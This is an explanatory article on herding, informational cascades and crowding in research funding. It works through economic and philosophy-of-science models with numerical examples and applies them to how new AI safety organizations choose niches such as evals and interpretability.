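# Herding and me-too entry in research funding, and what they explain about crowded niches in AI safety

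## What is a crowded research niche, and when is crowding a waste?

A research niche is crowded when one more team would achieve more by working on something else. Economists, sociologists and philosophers of science have modeled how researchers, funders and new organizations come to work on the same few topics, and they have tested some of these models, mostly in biomedicine. The models may also help explain the choices of new organizations in AI safety, where grantmakers and grantees wonder whether too many newcomers take up the same work.

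An AI safety organization is a group whose main purpose is to reduce the harm that AI systems could do, especially severe harm from very capable systems. It may be a nonprofit, a company, a university group or a government institute. Many of these organizations work on evaluations ("evals"), which test what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how dangerous it might be. Others work on interpretability, which tries to explain a system's behaviour from its internal workings. When another group announces a set of evals, observers ask whether the field needed it, because skilled staff and grant money are scarce and some problems may have nobody working on them. Counting organizations by topic, as in the data a later section examines, shows where the groups are but cannot show that there are too many of them.

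### The terms

A niche is a line of work narrow enough that the organizations in it compete for the same grants, staff and users. Interpretability as a whole may be too broad, since two groups with different methods and users may hardly compete. Sociologists of organizations use the word similarly. In *Networks, Knowledge, and Niches*, Podolny and Hannan used patents and patent citations to identify the niches of semiconductor firms, and found evidence that crowding worsens a firm's prospects.

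That finding is about what happens to the firm. A funder has more reason to care about what the whole field gets, so it needs a different definition. The marginal value of a team is what one more team adds to the total result of a niche. A niche is crowded when a team's marginal value would be higher in another niche, so a niche with two teams may be crowded even if one with forty is not.

Clustering means that many teams work on the same thing, whether or not that is wasteful. Teams herd when their motive for choosing a topic is that others chose it, rather than their own evidence. The philosopher Michael Strevens's *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) instead uses "herding" for an outcome, in which a research program has far more researchers than the optimum. Herding in this sense is wasteful by definition and need not involve copying. Here, we use "crowding" for the outcome and "herding"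 only for the motive.

A me-too entrant is a late entrant whose work closely resembles that of organizations already in the niche. The phrase comes from the drug industry and suggests imitation, but a company whose drug comes second may have started work at the same time as the winner and lost the race. *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D: a race or imitation?* (DiMasi and Faden, 2011) raises this issue.

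### Why clustering proves neither herding nor waste

Financial economists have spent the most effort on separating herding from behavior that only looks like it. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) say that an investor herds if she would have made an investment without knowing what others had decided, but drops it on learning that they stayed out (or the reverse). They contrast this with "spurious herding", in which people who face similar problems with similar information make similar choices. If interest rates rise and every fund sells shares, the funds haven't copied each other, and the outcome is efficient. The equivalent in AI safety would be a dozen groups beginning to test for an alarming ability in the same month because a new model has it, when each group might have done so alone.

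People can also move together because they face the same constraints. In another of Bikhchandani and Sharma's cases, capital controls stop domestic investors from investing abroad, while foreigners may invest in either country. When prospects abroad worsen, the foreigners buy domestic shares and the domestic investors sell to them. This looks like one herd buying and another selling, but each investor has only responded to the available options. Similarly, when many research groups depend on one funder and it offers money for evals, they may all propose evals without being influenced by each other.

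The presence of other researchers can also make the work itself more valuable. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) counts academics who choose a "hot" topic among his examples of people influenced by the crowd. His explanation is that people infer things from each other's choices. He distinguishes this from complementarities, where some activities are more worthwhile when others do related things. A newcomer drawn to a niche because others work there may gain shared software, data and colleagues who can check the newcomer's results.

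All these processes can produce the same pattern in who works on what. Devenow and Welch (1996), who include the choice of "what research to work on" among the places where herding occurs, warn that correlated purchases of popular stocks could reflect only correlated information. A summary from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) criticizes empirical researchers for looking for clustered trades and calling any they found herding. Bikhchandani and Sharma think it may be possible to subtract reactions to public news, but doubt that trading data can show whether the remaining clustering comes from an informational cascade, in which newcomers rationally ignore their own evidence and follow those before them, or from concern for reputation or pay. Founders of research groups write down their reasons more often than traders do, although they may tailor the reasons in a grant application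 to win funding.

In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) model a race to solve one important problem. The expected time to a solution is the problem's difficulty divided by the total "scientific capital" of everyone in the race, meaning their skill, equipment, money and contacts. Doubling that capital therefore halves the expected wait. A large crowd can be worthwhile when the problem is urgent, unless the work it has set aside matters more.

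In their model, paying attention to what others choose can also reduce clustering. Suppose three scholars, Alice, Bob and Carol, could try to decode an ancient script, with scientific capital of 10, 5 and 4. Entry costs each of them 4, and the prize is 20. Once Alice and Bob are at work, Carol's chance of winning is too small to justify the entry cost, so she does better to work on something else.

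### The planner's benchmark

We can call an arrangement of teams wasteful only by comparing it with a better one. The usual benchmark is an imaginary planner who knows what each niche is worth and sends every team where its marginal value is highest. In the philosophy of science, this benchmark goes back to *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990), which describes a "philosopher-monarch" with complete control over the scientific workforce.

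Kitcher imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. X-ray crystallography gives each chemist a better chance of success than guesswork with toy models. They all see this and choose crystallography, but they never find the structure because only model-building would have worked. Each chemist reasoned correctly and without copying the others. The community still did badly, because someone directing all the chemists would have assigned some of them to the less promising method as a hedge.

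He gave each method a return function, the probability that it delivers an answer when n people work on it. One of his two forms is p(1 − e^(−kn)), which rises quickly and then flattens. The probability approaches a maximum of p as people are added, and k sets how fast it does so. Suppose there are N chemists and, for simplicity, that the two methods cannot both succeed. If p₁ belongs to the better method, the monarch should assign (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/(2k) chemists to it. The monarch should divide the workforce whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is smaller than kN, so a large workforce or a small gap in promise between the methods favours division.

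Kitcher then replaced his high-minded chemists with egoists who want a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of winning, so an egoist compares the methods by their probability of success divided by the number of people on each. This gives egoists a reason to avoid crowded methods. Under some conditions they come very close to the monarch's division, and they do much better than colleagues who each pursue the most promising method. Competition for credit can therefore reduce crowding. How much it does so depends on the gap between a newcomer's expected share of the credit and how much the newcomer adds to the method's chance of success.

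### Six teams and two niches

For example, suppose niche A is worth 100 if somebody solves its problem, and niche B is worth 60. Six teams are available, and each has a 0.3 probability of solving the problem it works on, independently of the others. The chance that all n teams in a niche fail is 0.7^n, so the expected value of a niche worth v is v(1 − 0.7^n).

| Teams in niche | A: total | A: added by last team | A: share per team | B: total | B: added by last team | B: share per team |
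|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 | 30.6 | 12.6 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 65.7 | 14.7 | 21.9 | 39.4 | 8.8 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 76.0 | 10.3 | 19.0 | 45.6 | 6.2 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 83.2 | 7.2 | 16.6 | 49.9 | 4.3 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 88.2 | 5.0 | 14.7 | 52.9 | 3.0 | 8.8 |

The planner places the teams one at a time, each where it adds most. This puts four teams in A and two in B, for a total of 106.6. (Kitcher's formula, with the two values in place of his two probabilities, gives 3.7 teams in A.) The best available arrangement therefore clusters teams in A.

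If the teams instead choose for themselves and those in each niche share its value equally, the planner's arrangement does not last. A team in B collects 15.3 but would collect 16.6 as the fifth team in A, so it moves. After that, no team gains by moving. A team that left A would get 15.3 in B, and the one team left in B would drop from 18.0 to 14.7 by joining A. The total is now 101.2, about 5 percent below the planner's. Niche A is crowded in the exact sense, because its fifth team adds 7.2 there and would add 12.6 in B.

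The fifth team collects 16.6 but adds only 7.2. The other 9.4 comes from the four teams already there, whose shares each drop from 19.0 to 16.6. This is business stealing, the part of an entrant's reward that comes out of earlier entrants' rewards and adds nothing to the total. The term comes from *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986), which uses it to explain why a market can attract too many firms. None of the six teams has herded, because each knows the true values and acts on them. Each would also be right to say that A is the more important problem. Their self-interest still does the field some good, because the total would have been only 88.2 if every team had gone to the more valuable niche regardless of the others, as Kitcher's first chemists did.

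Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, prove a general version of this result for a fixed supply of researchers and many problems. Competing researchers move until the average value per researcher is the same in every active area, whereas a planner equalizes marginal value. Business stealing occurs in both A and B, but it distorts the choice between them because it accounts for a larger fraction of a new team's reward where the crowd is larger. The fraction is 57 percent for the fifth team in A and 18 percent for a second team in B. In the paper's standard case, hot areas therefore get too many people and the rest too few. Hopenhayn and Squintani roughly calculate that a planner would do up to about 20 percent better, depending on how unequal the problems are in value.

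They also consider time, which a single round of choices leaves out. A good problem left open today can still be solved later. The planner takes that into account and is in less of a hurry, while a competitor who waits mostly leaves the prize to somebody else.

The bias disappears if a given percentage increase in researchers raises the chance of discovery by the same percentage at every scale, because business stealing then takes the same fraction everywhere. It may also disappear if researchers can switch problems at no cost and never duplicate each other's work. Rewards can correct it too. Kleinberg and Oren's *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* shows that a community can become more productive when some questions earn more credit than they deserve. In the six-team example, a funder who paid for niche B as though it were worth 66 would get the planner's arrangement, since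 a team in B would then collect 16.8 and have no reason to leave.

### What the example assumes

The arithmetic assumes that teams succeed or fail independently, split the credit equally and know what each niche is worth. Later sections relax these assumptions. Assuming independence overstates the value of large niches, because teams that use the same method tend to fail together. The fourth team in A then adds less than 10.3, and crowding sets in sooner. Credit may also be split unequally, with an established group taking most of it, which makes the niche less attractive to a newcomer than the table suggests. In a young field, the most doubtful assumption may be that teams know what a niche is worth, since teams that are unsure have a reason to treat the choices of others as evidence.

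The example also assumes that every niche gives its best returns at the start. Kitcher's other return function is S-shaped, with progress that is slow until a critical mass of people has assembled, then fast, then slow again. Under that curve, a team that leaves a busy niche for an empty one on its own achieves and earns little, although several teams moving together would do well, so everyone may stay put. Comparing what one more team would add in each niche also misses the problem, because the gain appears only when a group moves. Kitcher's remedy was a degree of autocracy, with laboratory directors who can take their whole staff with them.

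Finally, all six teams can see where the others are. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested how much this matters by simulating 500 scientists who chose between two projects. The projects had equal value and the same maximum chance of success, but one needed more people to reach that maximum. Each scientist earned what he or she added, so business stealing played no part. They placed the scientists at random on a surface 35 units square whose opposite edges join, where distance represents how readily two people communicate, and varied how far each scientist could see. When everyone could see everyone else, at a range of about 24 units, the scientists divided themselves well. At 12 units or less, a majority worked on the easier project, which was a severe misallocation for a community of that size. Below 7 units, nobody worked on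 the harder project. These scientists crowded together because they could not see one another, which is close to the opposite of herding.

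## How can careful newcomers all copy the same choice?

Newcomers who can see one another may also crowd together because a team that finds others in a niche may infer that they knew something in its favour, and so give less weight to its own doubts. When teams choose one after another, each can reason this way without making a mistake, and all of them can still end up in the worse niche. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explained how such informational cascades form, as Banerjee did independently.

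In Banerjee's example, a hundred people arrive one after another and choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all know that A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one, and each also has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first. The second person sees her go into A, infers that her tip cancels his, and chooses A because of the 51 percent chance. He would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and reasons the same way he did. All hundred eat at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

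### A line of teams and two niches

Suppose that teams choose in turn between niches A and B. One niche is better, and at the start each is equally likely to be the better one. Every team has some private evidence, perhaps from a pilot experiment, that points to the better niche 60 percent of the time, and the teams' errors are independent. A team can see what earlier teams chose but not the evidence behind their choices. If the two niches look equally good, it tosses a coin. This is the simplest model in Bikhchandani and colleagues' 1992 paper, with the accuracy set to 60 percent.

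Let A be the better niche, though no team knows this. The first team has only its own evidence and follows it, so the second team can infer that evidence from the first team's choice. If the second team's evidence agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two pieces of evidence cancel and it tosses the coin. Both teams therefore choose A with probability 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 0.48, and both choose B with probability 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6/2) = 0.28. They split with the remaining probability of 0.24.

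Suppose a third team has seen two others choose A, but its own evidence favours B. The probability of two choices of A in a row is 0.48 if A is better and 0.28 if B is. The probability of evidence for B is 0.4 if A is better and 0.6 if B is. Multiplying gives 0.192 for A and 0.168 for B, so A still has a 53 percent chance of being the better niche. The third team therefore chooses A, as it would have if its evidence had favoured A. Later teams can't infer its evidence from its choice, so the fourth team and every team after it must do the same calculation with the same numbers.

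If the first two teams split, their evidence cancels and the third team decides as if it were first. Each pair of teams has a 76 percent chance of starting a cascade, so the chance of no cascade after ten teams is below one in a thousand. In the long run, 63 percent of lines (0.48/0.76) lock into the better niche and 37 percent into the worse one. If private evidence is correct with probability p, the probability of the right cascade is p(p + 1)/(2(1 − p + p²)).

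A team with nobody to watch would choose correctly 60 percent of the time, so watching the others has added only three percentage points. If the teams pooled their evidence, a majority vote of 101 private findings would be right about 98 percent of the time. The line does much worse because most of the findings never affect a choice. A team that followed its own evidence would inform all its successors, but it has no reason to do so because it would lower its own chance of being right. Banerjee calls this effect on later teams the "herd externality".

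The loss from seeing other people's choices but not their evidence remains large even when private evidence is good. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021; final version 2024), compares what people gain by watching choices with what they would gain by seeing all the evidence. In this simple model, watching choices always yields less than half of the possible gain, and about 8 percent of it when private evidence is 60 percent accurate.

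### What breaks a cascade

A cascade with a thousand followers rests on no more evidence than one with three, because only the choices that started it carried information. Cascades therefore don't become firmer as more people join, unlike conformity that comes from fear of punishment or the usefulness of a shared standard. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that a public finding can break a long cascade even if it is less reliable than one person's private evidence. In the two-niche example, suppose somebody publishes a result that favours B, and such results are right only 54 percent of the time. That is enough to make the next team follow its own evidence again, whichever way it points.

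They also calculated that occasional public findings make the right cascade more likely. When each person's private evidence is right 75 percent of the time, a line of 1,000 people ends in the right cascade with probability 0.81. The probability rises to 0.86 with an average of one public finding of the same quality over the whole sequence, and to 0.98 with an average of ten.

Public evidence can do harm, however, if it arrives too early. Suppose that before any team has chosen, somebody publishes a report that is right 61 percent of the time. The report is slightly better than any team's private evidence, so every team follows it and is right 61 percent of the time. The first two teams are right one percentage point more often than they would have been without the report, but later teams do worse, because they would have been right up to 63 percent of the time. A weak but widely read early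 result could do this to a new research field. Public evidence doesn't have this drawback once a cascade has begun, because teams' choices have already stopped revealing their private evidence.

Better-informed people can do harm or good depending on when they choose. In the example, a latecomer whose evidence is right more than 63 percent of the time will go against the cascade if that evidence points the other way. If others know that the latecomer is better informed, they learn from the choice; otherwise, in the model, they dismiss it as a mistake. If the same person chose first, they would start a cascade at once, and everyone's choice would rest on a single piece of evidence. But Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that the best-informed person has the least to gain from waiting and so may well go first. Their later survey mentions a remedy from the Talmud, in which the judges of the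 ancient Hebrew high court voted from least to most senior.

Overconfidence can help too. The survey describes work by Bernardo and Welch on entrepreneurs who overrate their own evidence and so act on it when a more modest person would defer. If the second team in the example is slightly overconfident, it follows its own evidence instead of tossing the coin, and the share of lines that end in the better niche rises from 63 to 66 percent. If every undecided team did the same, the share would be 69 percent, and about three lines in ten would still go wrong.

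Banerjee suggests preventing the earliest choosers from seeing one another's choices. If the first 11 teams chose this way, each would be right only 60 percent of the time, but their choices would reveal 11 pieces of evidence. Later teams could follow the majority and be right 75 percent of the time. Teams that did not yet know their place in a long line might all agree to this rule, although those that ended up near the front would have preferred to see the earlier choices.

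Even a suspicion that circumstances have changed can make a crowd switch. In one of the survey's examples, there is a 5 percent chance that the better option has changed, and the crowd switches with a probability of over 9 percent. If conditions keep changing, the evidence behind any cascade becomes outdated and people eventually return to their own judgement. Long-lived crowding in a fast-moving field would therefore need some cause besides a cascade.

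### Laboratory tests

Experimenters can control what each person knows, which is hardly possible with real researchers. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Anderson and Holt asked participants to guess which of two urns was in use and paid them for correct guesses. Two-thirds of the balls in one urn were of one kind, and two-thirds of the balls in the other urn were of the other kind. Participants took turns drawing a ball in private and announcing a guess, so each knew the earlier guesses but not the earlier draws. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made one possible.

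Later work found that people copy less readily than the theory predicts. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 experiments of this type and estimated which choice would have paid best in each situation. When participants would have done better by following others against their own evidence, they did so less than half the time. The average participant switched only when the odds that their own evidence was wrong exceeded two to one, although anything better than even odds should have been enough. In the working-paper version, Weizsäcker reported that participants earned 53 percent of the possible payoff in these situations, hardly more than by guessing.

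This probably overstates the reluctance. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) commented on Weizsäcker's paper in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*. They objected that he had estimated the accuracy of the private evidence from the draws that happened to occur, although participants knew the true accuracy. When they applied his method to simulated players who sometimes made mistakes but had no bias, these players also appeared reluctant to follow others.

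They then applied the true figures to a similar set of experiments, covering 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants. The average participant switched once the chance that their own evidence was wrong reached 61 percent, compared with 68 percent in Weizsäcker's analysis. When participants should have followed others, they did so 60 percent of the time instead of 44 percent, and they earned 87 percent of what the best choice would have paid. When they should have trusted themselves, they did so 92 percent of the time. The same three researchers ran another experiment, with almost 20,000 observations, and found hardly any bias. The evidence therefore suggests that people are somewhat reluctant to copy, but how reluctant is uncertain.

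Even a mild reluctance to follow others would matter in the two-niche example, where the third team ignores its own evidence because there is a 53 percent chance that the evidence is misleading. Suppose that every team instead requires a 61 percent chance and knows that the others do too. One niche then needs a lead of three choices before any team ignores its own evidence, and 77 percent of lines of teams end in the better niche. This reluctance slightly lowers some teams' chances of choosing the better niche but helps the teams that come after them.

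Participants in these laboratory experiments know exactly how reliable everyone's evidence is, while founders of research groups can only guess. Most of the experiments also leave out reputational herding, in which people copy others because being wrong alongside them does less damage to their reputation. In a field experiment cited in the survey, financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' mistaken choices over their own evidence, so expertise does not rule out cascades.

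### How closely does research fit?

In the basic model, teams see earlier teams' choices but not their evidence, whereas researchers publish much of theirs. If each team could also see all the earlier evidence, a long line of teams would still cluster, but eventually in the better niche. Cascades are thus more plausible where the relevant evidence stays private, as with unpublished failures or a founder's hunch about which methods will work. Talking does not always fix the problem. Banerjee notes that if people benefit even slightly from others making the same choice, everyone has a motive to claim evidence in favour of the option they chose.

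Cascades also depend on coarse choices. A founder who must pick one topic reveals little about their confidence. A funder who can vary the size of a grant reveals more, because even a small change of opinion changes the amount, which others can see. Adding a few options does not always prevent a cascade, though. In the survey's example, evidence is right 70 percent of the time and the penalty grows with the square of the error. If people can choose only the two extremes, the first person follows the evidence. If they can also choose a halfway option, the first person takes it whatever the evidence shows, and successors learn nothing. Others may learn just as little from a research group that divides its effort equally between two topics.

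Reviewers' decisions may fit the model better than choices of topic. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a paper that one journal has rejected. A referee at a second journal who hears of the rejection becomes more inclined to reject the paper, and a referee at a third who knows of both rejections is even more inclined to do so. Only rejections can cascade, because the first acceptance ends the sequence. A grantmaker who learns that another funder has turned down an unusual proposal could reason the same way.

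Scientists can also gather in one field when they share all their information and no cascade is possible. *Maximizing the value of science* (Mandler, 2011) models scientists who all see the value of every finished project. The first project in a new field is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, and each follow-up is worth one more or one less than the project it builds on. A scientist who can follow up a project worth 1 therefore expects 1 from doing so and 0 from opening a new field, and chooses the follow-up. But a successful new field gives later scientists a series of good projects, and they can abandon an unsuccessful one after a single attempt. Opening new fields can therefore be worth more to science than to the scientist who does it, and rewarding scientists by citations does not always remove this difference.

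Mandler calls this herding, but the scientists in his model respond to the same public evidence and do not defer to one another. More openness would stop a cascade, but here it can make the problem worse. He illustrates this with particle physics in the late 1960s, when much of the profession had adopted the bootstrap model. An isolated group in the Soviet Union kept working on gauge fields, which later became the basis of the standard model.

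### When crowding stops the copying

The basic model differs most from research in how it treats rewards. It assumes that a choice is equally rewarding however many others make it, which is roughly true of restaurants with plenty of tables, but a research niche becomes less rewarding as it fills. Banerjee conceded that his analysis might overstate herding for this reason, and he named academia as a place where being first matters most. He showed that people rely on their own evidence for longer when there is a larger prize for being first to find the right option, but that a big enough crowd still persuades them to join unless the prize is very large.

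The six-team example from the previous section illustrates how strong the effect of sharing can be. This version keeps the same odds of success and equal shares, but one of the two niches is worth 100 and the other nothing, and each team has private evidence that is right 60 percent of the time. In the valuable niche, a team expects 30.0 if it is alone and 21.9 if it is one of three. If the second team's evidence conflicts with the first team's choice, it now prefers the empty niche instead of tossing a coin. Two choices of A therefore show that both teams had evidence for A.

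A third team with evidence for B estimates a 60 percent chance that A is the valuable niche. It expects 0.6 × 21.9 = 13.1 from joining A and 0.4 × 30.0 = 12.0 from going to B alone, so it ignores its evidence and joins A. A fourth team with evidence for B would expect only 0.6 × 19.0 = 11.4 from A, less than the 12.0 from B, so it would go to B and the cascade would end after one team.

Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues (2014) worked out the general conditions in *Congested Observational Learning*. In their model, a person gains 1 by choosing the better option and loses an amount that rises with the number of predecessors who chose the same one. People cannot keep making the same choice forever if one option can become so much more crowded than the other that someone would take the emptier one even when certain it was worse. For example, if each predecessor reduces a newcomer's payoff by 0.1,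 a lead of more than ten drives away even a newcomer who is certain that the crowded option is better.

Newcomers can keep copying forever if the extra loss from crowding in the popular niche stays small. This may happen when the loss depends on the proportion of predecessors in a niche rather than their number, because a proportion cannot exceed 100 percent. Copying can then persist if the loss from joining a niche that every predecessor chose is smaller than the gain from being right. Something similar may happen in research when a funder's budget for a niche grows with the number of applicants. Newcomers then notice little crowding, even if each of them adds less than the one before. If the work is more rewarding when others do it too, newcomers have more reason to join them, and Banerjee found that strong enough returns of this kind lead everyone to choose the same option.

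Teams can spread out across niches without having learned anything. If crowding makes a niche unattractive enough, each newcomer takes the emptier one, whatever its private evidence shows. The teams then alternate between A and B, and others can learn from their choices only which niche had more room. Eyster and colleagues call this an information cascade without a herd, and show that it must eventually occur when each predecessor in a niche makes it less valuable to newcomers by the same fixed amount. Teams spread evenly across a field's topics could therefore be as badly informed as teams all working in a single niche.

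How much people learn before that point depends on the size of the crowding penalty. When private evidence is right two-thirds of the time and there is no penalty, public confidence that a given option is better never rises above 80 percent. With a penalty of 0.1 per predecessor, confidence eventually settles above 96 percent or below 4 percent. With a penalty of 0.01, it settles above 99.6 percent or below 0.4 percent. People eventually learn more when the penalty is small but nonzero because they return to their private evidence repeatedly before they start to alternate.

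But crowding costs also make learning slower. At a cost of 0.01, once two matching choices have started a cascade, a newcomer with contrary evidence won't act on that evidence until one niche leads the other by 34 teams. A young field may not have that many teams, so with a mild crowding cost, the outcome could in practice be the same as in the basic model.

Experimental results are mixed on how strongly people respond to crowding costs. Eyster and colleagues cite two studies. In an internet experiment by Drehmann and colleagues (2007), crowding costs shortened runs of identical choices only modestly. In a laboratory experiment by Owens (2010), participants responded strongly to both the costs and the benefits of making the same choice as others.

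## Do career rewards draw researchers to busy topics?

How strongly a crowded topic deters newcomers depends on how crowding affects their rewards. In academic science the main reward is credit, which leads to jobs, grants and prizes. Scientists award it by the priority rule, under which the first person to make a discovery gets the credit and a rival who was a week away from the same result gets little or none. Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) defends this rule as a way to spread researchers across research programs. The rule spreads them because each researcher's chance of credit shrinks as a program fills up, which is also why Kitcher's egoists avoided crowded methods.

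In the six-team example, the rule of paying only the first team to succeed gives a higher total than paying every team that succeeds. Under this rule, teams expect the equal shares used in the example, which led five teams to choose niche A and one to choose niche B, for a total of 101.2. If the funder instead paid every successful team the full value of its niche, a team would expect 30 in A and 18 in B however many others were there. All six would choose A, and the total would drop to 88.2.

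This comparison assumes that a second success in the same niche is worth nothing. Strevens argues that the priority rule suits science because repeating a discovery usually brings society little extra benefit. If every success were worth as much as the first, the planner would put all six teams in A, and rewarding only the winner would wrongly drive one of them out. Strevens gives an intermediate case in *Herding and the quest for credit*. Two cures for one disease may help partly different patients, so together they do more good than either alone, but less than the sum of their separate benefits.

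Repeating a discovery is also valuable when the original finding may be wrong. Romero's *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that the defence of the priority rule assumes findings can be replicated, while the rule systematically discourages checking them. A niche could then have too many people racing for new results and too few testing old ones.

Strevens (2013) considers several ways the rule might fail and leave a program with far too many researchers. One is a shared bias, such as favoring a "predictive" program more than its merits justify. The chance of credit falls as more researchers join, which limits the effect of the bias, but Strevens concludes that it can't undo the bias completely. In the six-team example, if every team overrated niche A by a tenth, the sixth team would expect 16.2 there and would still prefer the 18.0 it could get alone in B. If they overrated A by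 a quarter, the sixth team would expect 18.4 there and join the others.

### Who enters the race for a big problem?

Career rewards can draw too few researchers to an important problem as well as too many. In the model by Bergstrom and colleagues, researchers enter a race if their chance of winning justifies the resources needed to enter, and the most likely outcome is that those with the most scientific capital enter and the rest stay out. For society, however, the value of an additional entrant depends on how much sooner they would bring the solution.

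The three scholars who could decode an ancient script show how far these interests can diverge. Alice, with scientific capital of 10, would take 0.50 units of time on average if she worked alone. Adding Bob, whose capital is 5, reduces the average wait to 0.33, and adding Carol, whose capital is 4, reduces it to 0.26. Suppose society loses a fixed amount for each unit of time without a solution, bears the entry cost of 4 per person, and does not discount the future. Bob's entry is then worthwhile for society only if the loss is more than 24 per unit of time, and Carol's only if it is more than 57. But with the prize fixed at 20, Bob enters and Carol stays out whatever the loss. The race therefore has one scholar too many if the loss is below 24 and one too few if it is above 57.

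Credit for partial results can also determine which part of a problem gets crowded. Bergstrom and colleagues describe two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, studying how a bacterium spread from songbirds to ducks and geese. They must first sequence genomes, which earns the winner 60, and then work out the mechanism, which earns 30. Elton has less scientific capital than Daniela (6 against 10). If they can publish the sequencing separately, both compete to do it. Elton then drops out, because he would have to put in 6 to enter the second stage and would expect to gain only 5.6. The complete solution takes 2.44 units of time on average. If only the complete solution earned credit, both would stay to the end and it would take 2.31 on average, even though neither could build on the other's sequencing. In this example, crediting partial results slows the research slightly, contrary to the usual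 view that sharing them always speeds it up.

### A simulation of followers

Some researchers may simply be reluctant to try approaches that nobody has tried. *Modeling herding behavior and its risks* (Weisberg, 2013) simulates the effect of this reluctance with a model that Weisberg and Muldoon published in 2009. Each square on a 101 by 101 grid represents a possible approach to a topic, and its height represents the significance of what that approach would reveal. Most squares are worthless, but the grid has two hills. Scientists start in the worthless region and can see which of the eight neighbouring squares others have explored and what they found. "Followers" move to the best of the explored neighbouring squares if it is better than their own. "Mavericks" prefer squares that nobody has explored.

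In these simulations, 400 followers explored only 17 percent of the significant approaches, while 400 mavericks explored 90 percent in a fifth of the time. Weisberg then tried to help the followers by letting them see farther. When 150 followers could see 20 squares away, they explored about 40 percent of the significant approaches instead of 10 percent. A small increase in range made them do worse, because it mostly showed them more of the worthless region. He also let followers take an occasional risk by jumping two squares in the most promising direction. A US National Science Foundation program that set aside $24 million of a $5.5 billion budget for potentially transformative research inspired this change. With a 2 percent chance of a jump in each round, 200 followers explored 20 percent of the significant approaches instead of 10 percent. Raising the chance to 10 percent increased this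 only to 24 percent, and Weisberg concluded that herding is very hard to break.

However, a programming error probably caused much of the followers' failure. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) examined the code for the 2009 model. Weisberg described the scientists in that model as identical to those in his basic 2013 simulations. The code let followers move to an explored square that was only as good as their own, although the published rule required a better one. A follower in the worthless region would take one step, return to the square it had just left, and repeat this forever. Most followers therefore got stuck copying themselves. The jumps in Weisberg's experiment may have helped largely by freeing followers from this loop, so the experiment is weak evidence about grants for risky research.

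With the error corrected, 100 followers explored 23 percent of the significant approaches, a larger share than 400 followers had explored before the correction. Avoiding others still helped on this landscape. When Alexander and colleagues put 50 mavericks and 100 followers together, the mavericks explored 19 percent and the followers 21 percent, though there were twice as many followers. But the mavericks did not make the followers more productive, contrary to what Weisberg and Muldoon had believed. Alexander and colleagues also tried more rugged landscapes with more dimensions, and found that learning from others helped only in particular circumstances, which scientists may have no way to recognize.

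### When citations reward company

Weisberg's model assumes that followers are cautious, and citations could give researchers a reason to be. A rival reduces a researcher's chance of being first but may also cite the researcher's papers. Olszewski (2018), in *A theory of citations*, modeled researchers who try to maximize their citations and found that they put too much effort into popular topics. He argues that the problem is likely to be worse in disciplines where people are about equally good at every topic than in those where talent is topic-specific.

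In the six-team example, a small reward for sharing a niche is enough to draw the last team into the crowded one. With five teams in A and one in B, the team in B collects 18.0 and would collect only 14.7 if it moved to A. Suppose that each team also gains 0.7 from every other team in its niche, because they cite one another. The sixth team would then collect 18.2 in A, so it would move, and the total, not counting the gains from citations, would drop from 101.2 to 88.2.

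*Academic Bubbles* (Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero, 2026) presents a model in which rewards of this kind keep researchers on a topic after bad news about it. Each field has at most one active topic, and a researcher can put effort into either working on an active topic or searching for a new one. Topics are found sooner when more people search, and they "mature" sooner when more people work on them. When a topic matures, everyone learns whether it was significant. Significant topics add to society's output, while insignificant ones reduce it because the effort was misallocated.

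When somebody finds a topic, a public signal marks it as promising or speculative, and later bad news can make a promising topic speculative. A speculative topic is at least as likely to be insignificant as significant, so society would do best if everyone dropped it and searched for another. But researchers have a reason to stay, because they collect citations while they work on an active topic and none while they search. The citations come faster when more people work on the topic, whether or not it turns out to matter.

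Lowery and colleagues show that if career incentives are strong enough, researchers continue to work on a speculative topic until it matures. They call this an academic bubble. If citations and prestige do not affect pay, researchers always abandon speculative topics. Suppose that a speculative topic has a 40 percent chance of being significant, and that completing it would add 10 to society's output if it is significant and subtract 10 if not. Completing it then reduces output by 2 on average. A researcher whose pay includes one-hundredth of society's output would lose only 0.02, and even a modest flow of citations would outweigh that.

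Citations reward researchers in this model even when their topic fails. This resembles reputational herding, except that the researchers have no private evidence to ignore. They have all heard the bad news and stay anyway, so publicizing it more widely would not disperse them. Unlike in the six-team example, a promising topic never becomes too full. Each additional researcher speeds it up by the same amount, and the best arrangement puts everyone on it, so the waste comes from researchers staying on a topic after bad news.

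Citations can also favour new topics. In Mandler's model of follow-up projects and new fields, the founder of a field may collect citations from all the work that grows out of it. In some cases, this can lead scientists to open too many new fields. The effect of citations on crowding therefore depends on whether later researchers cite the founder, and on whether the founder can wait for those citations.

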